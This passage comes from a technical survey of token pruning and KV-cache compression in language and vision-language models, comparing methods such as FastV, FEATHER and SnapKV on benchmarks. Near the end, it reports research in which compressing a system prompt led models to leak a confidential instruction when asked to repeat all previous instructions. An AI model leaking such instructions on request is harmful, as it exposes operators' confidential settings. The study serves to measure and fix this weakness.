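Anyone who uses one layer's ranking for later layers assumes that those layers need the same tokens. Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sparse Attention*, tested this by comparing the 1% of tokens that received the most attention in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring layers shared a moderate fraction of these tokens, but the overlap fell quickly with the distance between layers. The heads of layer 18 also ranked the tokens in different orders, so a list shared by all heads will leave out tokens that some of them rank highly.

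Comparing layers' lists of top tokens can exaggerate how much the layers disagree. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) found that neighbouring layers of a 69-billion-parameter model shared only 57.4% of their top tokens, but when a layer had to use its neighbour's list, that list covered 93.2% of the layer's attention. For example, suppose each layer keeps four tokens, and one layer gives 55% and 35% of its attention to its top two, 3% and 2% to the next two, and 1% each to five more. If its neighbour's list has the same top two and two of the 1% tokens, the lists share only half their tokens, but the neighbour's list covers 92% of the layer's attention.

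*Kascade* (2025) reports an even closer match. For most pairs of nearby layers, one layer's top tokens covered more than 98% of the attention that the other layer gave to its own top tokens. A ranking therefore seems to hold for several layers above the one it comes from. It is less clear whether it holds for the roughly 16 layers after FastKV's selection, even though the top tokens change more slowly there. Also, a token with only 1% of the attention may still be the digit needed for the answer.

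In *Token Sparse Attention*, each head picks its own tokens for the attention computation in every layer where the method is active. All tokens then continue to the next layer. The skipped tokens keep their hidden states, so a later layer can still use them. The method is active only in the half of the layers that change the hidden states least, because using it in all layers caused large losses.

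The researchers compared it with FastKV and GemFilter on RULER, using settings that made attention about 1.5 times as fast on a 128K-token text.

| Method | RULER at 4K tokens | RULER at 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.8 | 74.2 |
| *Token Sparse Attention* | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| FastKV | 94.3 | 72.4 |
| GemFilter | 92.5 | 73.2 |

Selecting tokens again at each layer clearly helped on short texts, but on the longest ones GemFilter did practically as well by selecting only once. The cuts were mild, however, and permanently discarding tokens should do more harm when a method drops 90% of the text. Keeping every token available to later layers also limits the savings, because the feed-forward parts still process all of them.

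### Limits that no choice of layer removes

All these methods rank the tokens before the model has written its answer. This matters little when it is clear from the question what to look for. On TriviaQA, CLAA scored 92.4 with 10% of the tokens, and the oracle scored 91.4. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, FastKV scored 39.0, CLAA 42.4 and the oracle 43.9. The two methods probably scored below the oracle because it is harder to tell from the wording of these questions where the answer is.

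To allow for several possible answers, *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) has the model write several continuations and estimates, across all of them, how much deleting each token would harm the output. Kang and Yoo's method instead lets the model write two tokens of the answer with the complete KV cache and only then shrinks the cache. With 128 tokens kept per head, this raised SnapKV's LongBench average in Llama 3.1 8B from 42.22 to 46.37, slightly above the 46.24 of the complete cache.

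Surprisingly, the better information about the answer added almost nothing, since the average was 46.33 when Kang and Yoo waited but used SnapKV's original scores. They suggest that the first words of an answer largely determine the rest. But waiting helped even a method that keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which came within 0.9 points of the complete cache. Two words can hardly replace everything that method deletes, so the result needs replication before anyone builds on it. Waiting also doesn't shorten prefill, because every layer has already processed the whole prompt.

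Summarisation is harder still. On MultiNews, where the model summarises a set of news articles, keeping only the oracle's top 10% of tokens lowered the score from 27.3 to 22.0. The other rankings' agreement with the oracle also hardly changed from layer to layer. McDanel and colleagues suspect that the important tokens change as the model writes. If so, no ranking made at the end of the prompt can be right for the whole summary.

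A second question causes the same problem on a larger scale. If someone asks about the Lyon plant and then about last year's profits, the tokens kept for the first question probably don't include the profits. GemFilter would have to select again from the full report, which takes 13/32 of the computation of a full prefill each time. Three questions would take as much computation as about 1.2 full prefills, while an ordinary model reads the report once and reuses its KV cache. Storing the keys and values of the first 13 layers would greatly reduce the computation for later selections, but it would take 41% of the memory of a complete cache.

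## How are image tokens pruned, and why do early layers choose badly?

For short answers, models can usually do without any image tokens from about the middle layers on, but by then they have already done about half the computation. To save more, a method has to drop some image tokens earlier and choose which ones. Scores from early layers are a poor basis for that choice, for images as for text. In the image case, researchers have traced the problem to scores that depend heavily on where a patch lies in the picture.

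### Dropping half the image after layer 2

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced FastV, the starting point for most later methods. FastV requires no training. It runs all tokens through the first K layers, ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive, drops the lowest R%, and runs the remaining layers on the rest. The kept tokens retain their hidden states and positions, so this is in-pass pruning.

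The FastV paper describes the score as the average attention from all other tokens. According to *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024), FastV in practice uses the attention from the last text token.

Let A(n) again be the cost of one layer for n tokens, by the formula given for DASH. With T layers in total and n̂ image tokens left after layer K, the share of the computation saved is

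1 − [K · A(n) + (T − K) · A(n̂)] / [T · A(n)]

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward width of 11,008. One layer takes about 93.3 billion operations for 576 image tokens and 46.0 billion for 288. With K = 2 and R = 50%, the total is 2 × 93.3 + 30 × 46.0, or about 1,566 billion. The full model needs 32 × 93.3, or about 2,986 billion, so FastV saves 48%. Chen and colleagues report 45%. The calculation gives the same figure if one adds 36 text tokens, which FastV never drops. (Endo and colleagues print the formula with the cost of a single layer in the denominator, which would make the saving negative, but the savings they report fit the version above.)

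The table gives the average over two captioning tests and two sets of questions.

| Image tokens dropped after layer 2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 73.6 |
| 50% | 69.7 | 73.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 90% | 55.2 | 65.3 |

On a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average score was 70.9 with all image tokens, 70.8 with the half that FastV chose and 70.1 with a random half. Keeping only FastV's half barely lowered the score, but a random half did almost as well, so the result is little evidence of how well FastV ranks tokens.

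The argument behind FastV is also weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the words of an answer gave to different parts of the prompt. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much as a token of the system prompt, the general instructions at the start. In the other 30 layers, it received only 1/472 as much. They suspect that a few "anchor" tokens collect the image's information early, which would make the image tokens redundant. However, the strongest anchors are in the system prompt, which comes before the image, so under the causal mask they can't contain anything about the picture. More likely, many heads are idle and put their attention on the opening tokens, as they do in text models. A head that puts 85% of its attention there may still get all the useful information it adds from the image.

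### Finding an object fails where other tasks succeed

Endo and colleagues tested FastV on a wider range of tasks. Their model combined the SigLIP vision encoder with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They dropped 75% of the image tokens after layer 3 (9% of the depth).

| Task | Benchmarks | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a statement about positions | VSR | 0.1% |
| Questions about diagrams | AI2D | 3.5% |
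| Counting | TallyQA | 3.7% |
| Saying whether an object is present | POPE | 4.8% |
| General questions about photographs | VizWiz, GQA, VQAv2 | 5.1% to 7.9% |
| Reading text in photographs | TextVQA | 42.0% |
| Locating a described object | RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg, OCID-Ref | 86.0% to 91.0% |

To locate an object, the model must give the coordinates of a box around it. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. Suppose both boxes measure 10 by 10 patches, and the model's box is 4 patches too far to the left. They share 60 patches and cover 140, so the overlap is 43% and the answer is wrong. The model therefore needs the patches along the object's edges as well as some idea of what the picture shows.

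The average score for locating objects fell from 53.2 to 5.9. Some of this loss is unavoidable, but Endo and colleagues point out that even the mildest pruning lowered the score. Dropping half the tokens lowered it by 45%, and the decline was roughly linear. If FastV removed the background first, mild pruning should have done little damage, because the background doesn't affect where the object is.

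Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses on TextVQA, but their prompts included text that a separate program had read from the image, so the model depended less on the image tokens. Endo and colleagues left this text out.

### Why the bottom of the picture wins

Across all the benchmarks, the tokens that FastV kept at layer 3 lay on average 80.7% of the way down the image. An even spread would give 50%. FastV's average was not far from the 87.5% it would get by keeping only the bottom quarter of the image, whatever the question.

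The model reads the patches row by row, which puts the bottom row closest to the question. Like many language models, Llama 2 marks positions with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which tends to favour nearby tokens. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query and a key match perfectly and each pair has length 1, their product is

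q · k = Σᵢ cos(Δ · θᵢ)

where Δ is the distance between the two tokens and θᵢ is the rotation per token for pair i. At distance 0, every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the pairs fall out of step and the sum tends to shrink.

For example, let the query and key each have two pairs of components, with rotations of 0.001 and 0.004 radians per token. If a perfectly matching patch lies 20 tokens before the end of the question, the product is cos 0.02 + cos 0.08, or about 2.00. If it lies in the top left corner, 595 tokens away, the product is cos 0.595 + cos 2.38, or about 0.10. Dividing both by √4 and applying the softmax gives the bottom patch about 2.6 times as much attention as the top one, though they show the same thing. In a real model, learned queries and keys can counteract this. Endo and colleagues cite research showing that shallow layers in text models put more weight on nearby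 tokens, and they expect the same of vision-language models.

Other studies found the same bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In *VScan*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept the half of the image tokens that received the most attention from the last token of the question. At layers 2 and 8 of 32, the kept tokens were mostly at the bottom of the image. By layer 16, they were closer to the centre, where the subject of a photograph usually is.

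Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a more persistent bias. They averaged the attention over 1,000 pictures from a captioning test and 1,000 from TextVQA. The two patterns were almost identical, and the highest-scoring positions stayed the same from layer to layer. But averages can look alike even when attention selects useful patches in each picture. Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, also found that text tokens on average attend somewhat more to later patches, but the pattern varied considerably between pictures, and early patches could score highly too. Attention among image tokens favoured late patches much more consistently. A score averaged over all tokens, as the FastV paper describes, would therefore make the bias worse.

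### Is the choice bad, or does the cut come too soon?

Pruning image tokens in later layers does less damage. When Endo and colleagues dropped 75% of the tokens after layer 16 or 24 instead of layer 3, performance hardly fell, even on locating objects. This could be because the selection is better in later layers, or because the model relies less on the dropped tokens by then. The PyramidDrop paper, which introduced a method that prunes in several steps, had favoured the second explanation.

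Endo and colleagues also tested keeping evenly spaced tokens, which helps separate the effect of when tokens are cut from the effect of which tokens are kept. The evenly spaced tokens are the same at any layer, so only the timing of the cut can change the result. Moving the cut from layer 3 to layer 8 raised the score for locating objects from 28.0 to 30.3 with evenly spaced tokens, and from 5.9 to 23.3 with FastV's ranking. If timing adds about two points in both cases, the other 15 points of FastV's gain come from a better choice of tokens.

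Endo and colleagues ran a more direct test using an improved version of the ranking, without position encoding. They took the tokens it chose at layer 3 or layer 8 and ran the whole model on those alone, as GemFilter does with text. The average score for locating objects was 17.7 with the layer 3 tokens and 28.3 with the layer 8 tokens.

The good result at layer 16 is harder to interpret, since many of the details have already reached the text tokens by then. Takezoe and colleagues avoided this problem in LLaVA-1.5-7B by always dropping 90% of the image tokens at layer 2, while taking the attention scores from a different layer each time. Scores from layer 8 of 32 (25%) onwards preserved over 95% of normal performance. The middle layers gave stable results, but the ranking became much worse again in the deepest layers, even though deleting tokens there does little harm. None of the five benchmarks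 tested whether the model could locate things in an image, so layer 8 may be too early for tasks that require this.

FastV may have done well on most tasks despite its poor choice of tokens because the top of the picture passes its information on in the first three layers, before the cut. To test this, Endo and colleagues recorded which tokens FastV kept and ran the model again with all the other image tokens deleted before the first layer. Scores were hardly lower on any task, so early transfer in the language model explains little of FastV's success. Without any image tokens, scores on most of the benchmarks fell substantially, so these tasks do require the picture, but apparently not much of it.

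The vision encoder may have already passed some information from the deleted patches to the kept ones. Even so, this result fits with the late-entry models described earlier, in which image tokens skipped the first few layers with little loss in performance.

### Repairing the early ranking

The simplest fix is to leave the position encoding out of the score. To select tokens, Endo and colleagues recomputed the last text token's attention without RoPE, but they kept RoPE everywhere else. They compared this with keeping evenly spaced tokens and with a combination of the two methods. All rows of the table use a cut of about 75%. The unpruned model scored 53.2 on locating objects and 54.9 on TextVQA.

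| Tokens chosen by | Locating, layer 3 | Locating, layer 8 | TextVQA, layer 3 | TextVQA, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV's score | 5.9 | 23.3 | 31.8 | 45.0 |
| The score without RoPE | 16.7 | 27.3 | 41.6 | 49.0 |
| Even spacing | 28.0 | 30.3 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Score without RoPE plus some evenly spaced tokens | 27.2 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 51.7 |

Removing RoPE from the ranking nearly triples the score for locating objects when tokens are pruned at layer 3. This supports the position-bias explanation, and the smaller gain at layer 8 fits a bias that fades with depth. But position bias can't be the only problem in the early layers, because at layer 3 even the ranking without RoPE does worse than a regular grid of tokens that ignores the question. At layer 8 the grid is still slightly better for locating objects, while the ranking is clearly better for reading text, where the answer usually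 sits in one small area. Combining the ranking with the grid gets some of its advantage from keeping more tokens, so at layer 3 it saves 61% of the computation, compared with 68% for the ranking alone.

The final method, FEATHER, makes the combined selection after layer 8, then prunes by the repaired score alone after layer 16, leaving only 3.3% of the image tokens. It scored 39.3 on locating objects while saving 64% of the computation, compared with 5.9 for FastV, which saved 68%. PyramidDrop, which prunes at layers 8, 16 and 24 using FastV's ranking of tokens, did much better than FastV, but FEATHER scored 36% higher than PyramidDrop.

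The size of the problem depends on the vision encoder. When Endo and colleagues combined SigLIP with a second encoder, DINOv2, FastV at layer 3 scored 27.2 on locating objects, instead of 5.9. Removing RoPE raised this to 37.2, and adding evenly spaced tokens raised it to 46.3. The methods ranked in the same order as with SigLIP alone.

Luan and colleagues corrected the bias differently, by multiplying the attention scores by a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the centre of the picture. They also noticed that high-scoring tokens come in clusters, such as neighbouring patches of the same wall. After choosing a token i, their method, AdaptPrune, therefore lowers the score of each nearby token j:

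s(j) ← s(j) · (1 − D₁ · D₂)

D₁ is close to 1 when the two patches are close together, and D₂ is close to 1 when their keys are similar. Suppose a second patch of wall has a score of 0.8, with D₁ = 0.9 and D₂ = 0.95. Its score falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.12, so a lamp with a score of 0.3 now ranks above it.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised FastV's score for captions on the NoCaps test from 74.2 to 99.3, close to the full model's 105.8. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the score rose only from 18.0 to 19.4, while the full model scored 28.1. The curve replaces a bias towards the bottom of the image with one towards the centre. This suits photographs, but the answer in a document can be anywhere on the page, which may be one reason the gain was so small.

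### Does the attention follow the question?

A ranking can be free of position bias and still ignore what the user asked. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, tested for this in current models. They took 300 pictures from each of four benchmarks, with two different questions about each picture, and divided every picture into eight regions. Then they hid one region at a time from the language model in all layers and measured how much less likely the right answer became:

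h(r) = L(region r hidden) − L(nothing hidden)

L is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over its tokens. If L rises from 0.2 to 1.7 when the model can't use the region with the chart's legend, that region has an importance of 1.5.

In each layer, Kang and colleagues compared this order of importance with the attention that the text paid to the eight regions, using Spearman's rank correlation. Then they swapped the questions, so that the attention from one question had to predict the important regions for the other. The gain from the right question is

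Δρ = ρ(matching question) − ρ(swapped question)

The swap is a good control for position bias. If a layer always favoured the bottom of the picture to the same degree, its attention would be the same for both questions and Δρ would be 0, even if the answers were often at the bottom.

Both the correlation and the gain were weak in early layers and much stronger at intermediate depths. The gain peaked at layer 22 of 36 (61% depth). The test is coarse because each region covers an eighth of the picture and may contain several dozen objects or lines of text. It also relies on blocking, but any disruption this causes could produce a gain only if it depended on the question.

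Kang and colleagues then selected tokens at different depths in three 36-layer models: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The figures are average scores on eight benchmarks, as a percentage of the unpruned model's score, with a nominal 80% of image tokens removed.

| Selection after layer | Relative depth | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
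| 9 | 25% | 82.1 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 84.9 |
| 18 | 50% | 90.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| 22 | 61% | 89.2 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| 27 | 75% | 87.5 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 90.7 |

All rows have the same budget, which Kang and colleagues calculate by adding up the number of image tokens in each layer. If the model selects tokens later, it carries the candidates through more layers and can keep fewer of them. This explains why layer 18 beats layer 22, even though attention follows the question best at layer 22. So the slight decline after the midpoint isn't evidence that deeper layers choose worse. The poor result at layer 9 is stronger evidence against early selection, because the budget there allows more tokens. But some of that loss may come from timing, because the dropped tokens are missing from the layers where most details reach the text.

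FastV also fails on these models when the answer depends on a small detail. When 80% of the image tokens were dropped after layer 2, Qwen3-VL-8B's NoCaps captioning score fell only from 63.5 to 61.5, but its ChartQA score fell from 83.5 to 29.1. Kang and colleagues did not measure how much of this loss comes from position bias.

### A first cut before the language model

Waiting until the middle layers to prune image tokens limits how much computation is saved, so several methods remove some tokens before the language model, using the vision encoder's attention or a small trained network. They use the question to choose among the remaining tokens only in the middle layers.

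| Method | First cut | Choice by the text's attention |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | None | Layer 2 of 32 (6%) |
| FEATHER | Layer 8 of 32 (25%), partly evenly spaced | Layers 8 and 16 of 32 (25% and 50%) |
| *LearnPruner* | Before the language model, by a trained network | Layer 12 of 32 (38%) |
| *STAR* | Before the language model, by the encoder's attention | Layer 14 of 32 (44%) |
| *VScan* | Before the language model, by the encoder's attention | Layer 16 of 32 or 14 of 28 (50%) |
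| Kang and colleagues | Before the language model, by the encoder's attention | Layer 18 of 36 (50%) |

*STAR* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops only 10% of the tokens before the language model and up to 95% by layer 14. When 29 of 576 tokens were left, LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score fell from 61.9 to 59.5 with STAR and to 45.7 with FastV. The comparison favors STAR because it counts only the tokens left at the end. STAR processes 518 tokens in each of the first 14 layers and 29 in each of the other 18, an average of about 243 per layer, while FastV with the same final number averages about 63. STAR reduced the time per picture only from 136 to 122 milliseconds.

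*VScan* first cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens to a quarter, then tested a milder second cut at various layers, keeping the average number of tokens equal. The GQA score was 56.8 with the second cut at layer 2, 57.2 at layer 8, and 58.7 at layer 16 or 20. The difference is small, but GQA is one of the tasks on which even a poor choice of tokens lowers the score only slightly. The difference between *VScan* and FastV was much larger when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to locate objects. With an average of a quarter of the tokens, *VScan* kept 80.7% of the full model's score and FastV kept 48.5%. Some of this advantage may come from the first cut, since *VScan* also merges each dropped token into the most similar kept one.

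*LearnPruner* prunes more heavily both before the language model and within it. To average 32 image tokens per layer, it passes about 55 of 576 to the language model and keeps about 18 after layer 12. With this pruning, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 94.8% of its average performance on eight benchmarks, none of which tested locating objects.

### What the vision encoder overlooks

The vision encoder processes the image without the question, so it has no position bias toward the question but also no information about which details matter. Many encoders have a class token, an extra token that summarizes the whole picture, and several methods keep the patches it attends to most. In examples from *VScan*, the class token attended to a wall and a person when the questions were about a pan and a leather bag. Pruning removed the relevant patches before the model processed the questions, so it answered wrongly.

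The class token's attention isn't even a reliable guide to what stands out. Takezoe and colleagues used a separate program to mark the foreground objects in pictures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Selecting patches by class-token attention worked better when the selection was limited to these objects, especially when few tokens were kept. Patches picked at random from the foreground did about as well as patches selected by class-token attention from the whole picture. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, patches of plain background that receive much of the attention although they contain little local detail.

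*LearnPruner* therefore trains a small network to score the patches, and also keeps a few that differ most from those already chosen. With an average of 64 tokens, this preserved 96.1% of normal performance, compared with 94.6% when using the class token. Also selecting by text attention at layer 12 raised it to 96.9%. *VScan* instead takes half its tokens from an early layer of the encoder, window by window, so that it keeps some from every part of the picture.

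Kang and colleagues prune image tokens in two steps. To cut a 1,000-token picture by 80%, they pass the encoder's top 360 tokens to the language model instead of its top 200, then use attention from the text to choose 200 of them halfway through the model's layers. The encoder alone would have dropped 39% to 45% of the final tokens. Compared with keeping the encoder's top 200 at the midpoint, choosing by text attention raised scores on infographic questions by 9 to 18 percentage points, measured relative to the full model. On MMStar, the gain was 0.1 to 3.8 points. In all three models, using text attention for the first cut, in the first layer, did worse than using the encoder.

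Pruning image tokens before the language model can also destroy information about their positions. In tests by Endo and colleagues, FasterVLM and VisionZip, which select tokens using only the encoder's attention, scored 5.7 and 8.5 on locating objects, about as badly as FastV. The researchers suspect this is because the kept tokens lose their original positions. When they shuffled the positions of all image tokens in the full model, without dropping any, its score fell from 53.2 to 8.0. A method can avoid this loss by keeping the remaining tokens' original position numbers.

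Dropping tokens after the vision encoder doesn't make the encoder any faster. At 80% pruning in Qwen3-VL-8B, Kang and colleagues' method cut the language model's prefill from 227 to 121 milliseconds, but the time to the first word fell only from 364 to 282 milliseconds.

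## What do accuracy tests miss when tokens are dropped?

An average score can stay high even when a model has almost completely lost an ability. Suppose a model scores 80 on each of ten tests, and dropping tokens lowers one of these scores to 10 without affecting the others. The average falls only to 73, and without that test it would stay at 80. FastV cut the score for locating objects by about nine tenths, but cut scores on most other tasks by less than a tenth.

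### Similar averages, different failures

Losses on individual questions can also be missed in an average, because gains on other questions offset them. For text, most of the evidence comes from eviction methods, which read the whole prompt and then delete entries from the KV cache. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *RAVEL-KV*, tested four of them with Mistral-7B on 1,331 requests from LongBench. The model averaged 51.2 out of 100 with the full cache and 46.3 when SnapKV kept 256 tokens. The average fell by about 5 points, but 16.3% of the requests lost more than 10. That share is probably higher among requests the model handled well with the full cache, because a request that scored 0 can't lose anything. With 4,096 tokens kept, only 1.1% of requests lost more than 10 points.

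In *KVDiagnosis*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how many of Qwen3-8B's correct answers became wrong on 2,600 long prompts. At their mildest settings, four methods stayed within 0.3 points of the full cache's average of 90.0, but they made between 0.8% and 2.0% of the correct answers wrong. Over all settings, SnapKV and TOVA, another eviction method, had similar averages of 84.8 and 85.7 but often failed on different questions. If each had made 100 correct answers wrong, typically no more than about 55 of those answers would have been the same.

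In 63.2% of the failures, the cache no longer fully covered the passages that contained the answer. In some others, the cache still held the passages, but they received little attention. Qiu and colleagues repaired 28 of 96 such failures by multiplying the weight of the relevant tokens by four before softmax normalisation. Doing the same for an equal number of irrelevant tokens repaired 6. So a model can fail to use the right tokens even when a method keeps them.

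### Many questions need only a coarse view

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared four pruning methods with simply shrinking the picture. If C is the share of image tokens to remove, the width and height have to shrink by a factor D, where

1 / D² = 1 − C

Dividing a picture's height and width by four removes 93.75% of its tokens. The table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's scores at this compression on MMBench, which asks general questions about pictures, and OCRBench, which tests reading text.

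| Method | MMBench | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Smaller picture | 66.4 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| FastV | 57.1 | 18.7 | 20.6 |
| VisionZip | 54.8 | 15.9 | 28.0 |
| DART | 53.4 | 33.7 | 19.2 |
| PruMerge+ | 48.4 | 14.4 | 30.0 |

The smaller picture scored higher than the pruning methods on MMBench, probably because many of the questions can be answered from a blurred view of the whole picture, while pruning leaves sharp fragments with gaps between them. On ChartQA, all four pruning methods did better than the smaller picture, though even the best lost more than half of the full score. But the smaller picture also scored higher on OCRBench, so pruning isn't always better when details matter. Shrinking the picture also speeds up the vision encoder.

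Liao and colleagues then built VTC-Bench, a filter that picks out questions that need detail. It first discards questions that the model gets wrong with the full picture. It classes the rest as easy if the model still answers correctly with the smaller picture, and as difficult if it doesn't. With 75% of the tokens removed, accuracy across the four methods was 85–87% on the easy questions, but only 50–54% on the difficult ones. With 93.75% removed, it fell to 70–77% on the easy questions and 30–36% on the difficult ones.

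The filter makes differences between pruning methods easier to see. On GQA at 96% compression, VisionZip led FastV by only 0.3 points on all questions but by 9.0 points on the difficult ones. However, the filter can't show that pruning is better than shrinking, because the smaller picture scores 0 on the difficult questions by definition. Suppose shrinking and another method each get 80% of the questions right, with unrelated errors. The other method would then get 80% of the difficult questions right without being any better at detail. Some difficult questions are also easy to guess, especially those with yes or no answers. Random pruning would have been a useful comparison, but Liao and colleagues did not include it.

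### Random pruning is hard to beat

*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares pruning methods with random selection on ten tests and three model families. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 11.1% of the image tokens kept. FastV and random selection dropped tokens after layer 2 of 28 (7% of the depth), while DivPrune selects a varied set of tokens before they enter the language model.

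| Task | Test | Full | Random | FastV | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | OCRBench | 78.3 | 31.1 | 18.9 | 40.8 |
| Mathematics | MathVista | 63.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 47.9 |
| Visual illusions and false claims | HallusionBench | 47.5 | 32.4 | 29.3 | 30.8 |
| General questions | MMBench | 79.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Saying whether an object is present | POPE | 87.5 | 74.5 | 69.2 | 78.3 |
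| School science | ScienceQA | 89.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| Following instructions | MIA-Bench | 70.2 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 62.2 |
| Average of ten tests | – | 69.3 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 52.9 |

FastV did worse than random selection on every task in the table, by the widest margin on reading text and general questions. But this depends on the model. In InternVL3-8B, at the same keep rate, FastV averaged 62.3 and random selection averaged 60.7.

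On LLaVA-1.5-7B, six of eight methods had a lower average score than random selection when a third of the tokens remained. But much of this result comes from one test, the Chinese version of MMBench, on which random selection scored 41.6 and DivPrune only 12.3. Without that test, DivPrune would average 55.1 and random selection 54.1. An average can also make a method look worse than it is on most tasks.

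Pruning image tokens sometimes raised InternVL3-8B's score for following instructions. The model scored 79.8 when DivPrune kept 22% of the tokens, compared with 72.2 without pruning. Peng and colleagues suggest that the text has more influence when there are fewer image tokens. If so, the higher score is weak evidence of how well the model still processes the image.

### Reading documents

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Prune*, found an even sharper contrast in the larger InternVL3-38B. When FastV kept only 10% of the image tokens, the model's score fell from 89.2 to 82.2 on MMBench and from 90.8 to 85.8 on POPE, but from 93.4 to 38.8 on the scanned documents of DocVQA. Someone who tested the model only on MMBench and POPE would not have noticed that it could hardly read documents any more.

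Some of this loss is avoidable. SGL, which ranks image tokens by the attention of a smaller vision-language model, scored 87.9 on DocVQA at the same keep rate. Its remaining errors were harder to spot in the average score because, when the ranking is strong, the losses fall on a few questions that depend on a small detail, such as one word or digit.

Li and colleagues try to detect such errors while the model is in use. In their method, PRUDENT, the large model first answers with about half the planned number of image tokens, and a small model answers from the full image. If the two answers differ, the cut may have removed the evidence, so the large model can answer again with twice the planned number. The average number of tokens stays at the planned level when about a quarter of the questions get this second attempt. With an average of 2.5% of the tokens, PRUDENT scored 85.5 on DocVQA,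 compared with 81.5 for SGL. The token budget doesn't include the small model's reading of the image.

Shrinking the image is also a strong baseline for documents, at least when the cut is mild. *PixelPrune* (2026) drops patches whose pixels are redundant, such as blank paper. On seven document tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 73.7, compared with 72.8 for shrinking the image and 59.8 for random selection. It kept between half and about three quarters of the tokens, depending on the test.

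### Instructions that disappear from the cache

A prompt often contains several instructions, and a test with one question per prompt can't show whether a model has lost one of them. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a certain language. As the methods deleted more of the cache, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction much sooner than others, without any warning to the user.

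The most worrying case was the system prompt, which companies often instruct models not to reveal. Chen and colleagues placed such an instruction before an ordinary one, compressed only the system prompt, and then either made a normal request or asked the model to repeat all previous instructions. With StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones, the model still followed the ordinary instruction well but revealed more of it as compression increased. At very high compression the model revealed less, because the cache no longer held enough of the text to repeat.

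The cause is easy to see in StreamingLLM. If a 50-token privacy instruction comes before a 50-token ordinary one and the cache can hold 50 tokens, StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 46. That leaves only 4 tokens of the privacy instruction but 46 of the ordinary one. SnapKV also favours the later instruction, because it ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues put the privacy instruction last, the models followed the ordinary one less well.

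Their fair eviction gives each instruction the same keep rate:

b₁ / n₁ = b₂ / n₂

Here n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b is the number kept. In the example, each instruction would keep 25 tokens. The researchers also tried protecting one phrase of the privacy instruction from deletion while keeping the overall compression the same. The gain shown in the table is half the rise in accuracy on the ordinary instruction plus half the fall in leakage. Accuracy and leakage are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gain is averaged over compression from 40% to 70%. If accuracy stayed the same and leakage fell by 0.44, the gain would be 0.22.

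| Eviction method | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 | Protected phrase, Llama 3 | Protected phrase, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SnapKV | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| TOVA | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| H2O | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| K-Norm | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Fair eviction helps most with StreamingLLM, which chooses tokens purely by position. In Qwen2.5, protecting the phrase worked better than fair eviction with the other four methods, so it matters which tokens survive as well as how many. Both remedies require someone to mark the instructions in advance. Keeping an equal share of each instruction also treats them all as equally important, although a privacy rule may deserve more space.

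These results don't carry over directly to methods that drop tokens while reading the prompt. Eviction happens after every layer has processed the full text. GemFilter and FastKV drop tokens earlier, so they could lose an instruction more completely. But they choose tokens after the user's question has arrived, whereas Chen and colleagues compressed the system prompt beforehand. Even so, a question about the Lyon plant would probably draw little attention to a privacy rule. Tests such as LongBench and RULER are unlikely to reveal the loss of that rule, because each prompt has only one task.

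### Right answers with unsound reasoning

When a model writes a long chain of reasoning, eviction can remove the steps that support the answer without changing the answer itself. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) let Qwen3-8B reason with a full cache, then compressed the cache for this reasoning, usually to 256 tokens, and had the model write its answer with an explanation. A language model judged whether each explanation was sound, and its verdicts matched a human's in 94.6% of 400 cases. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

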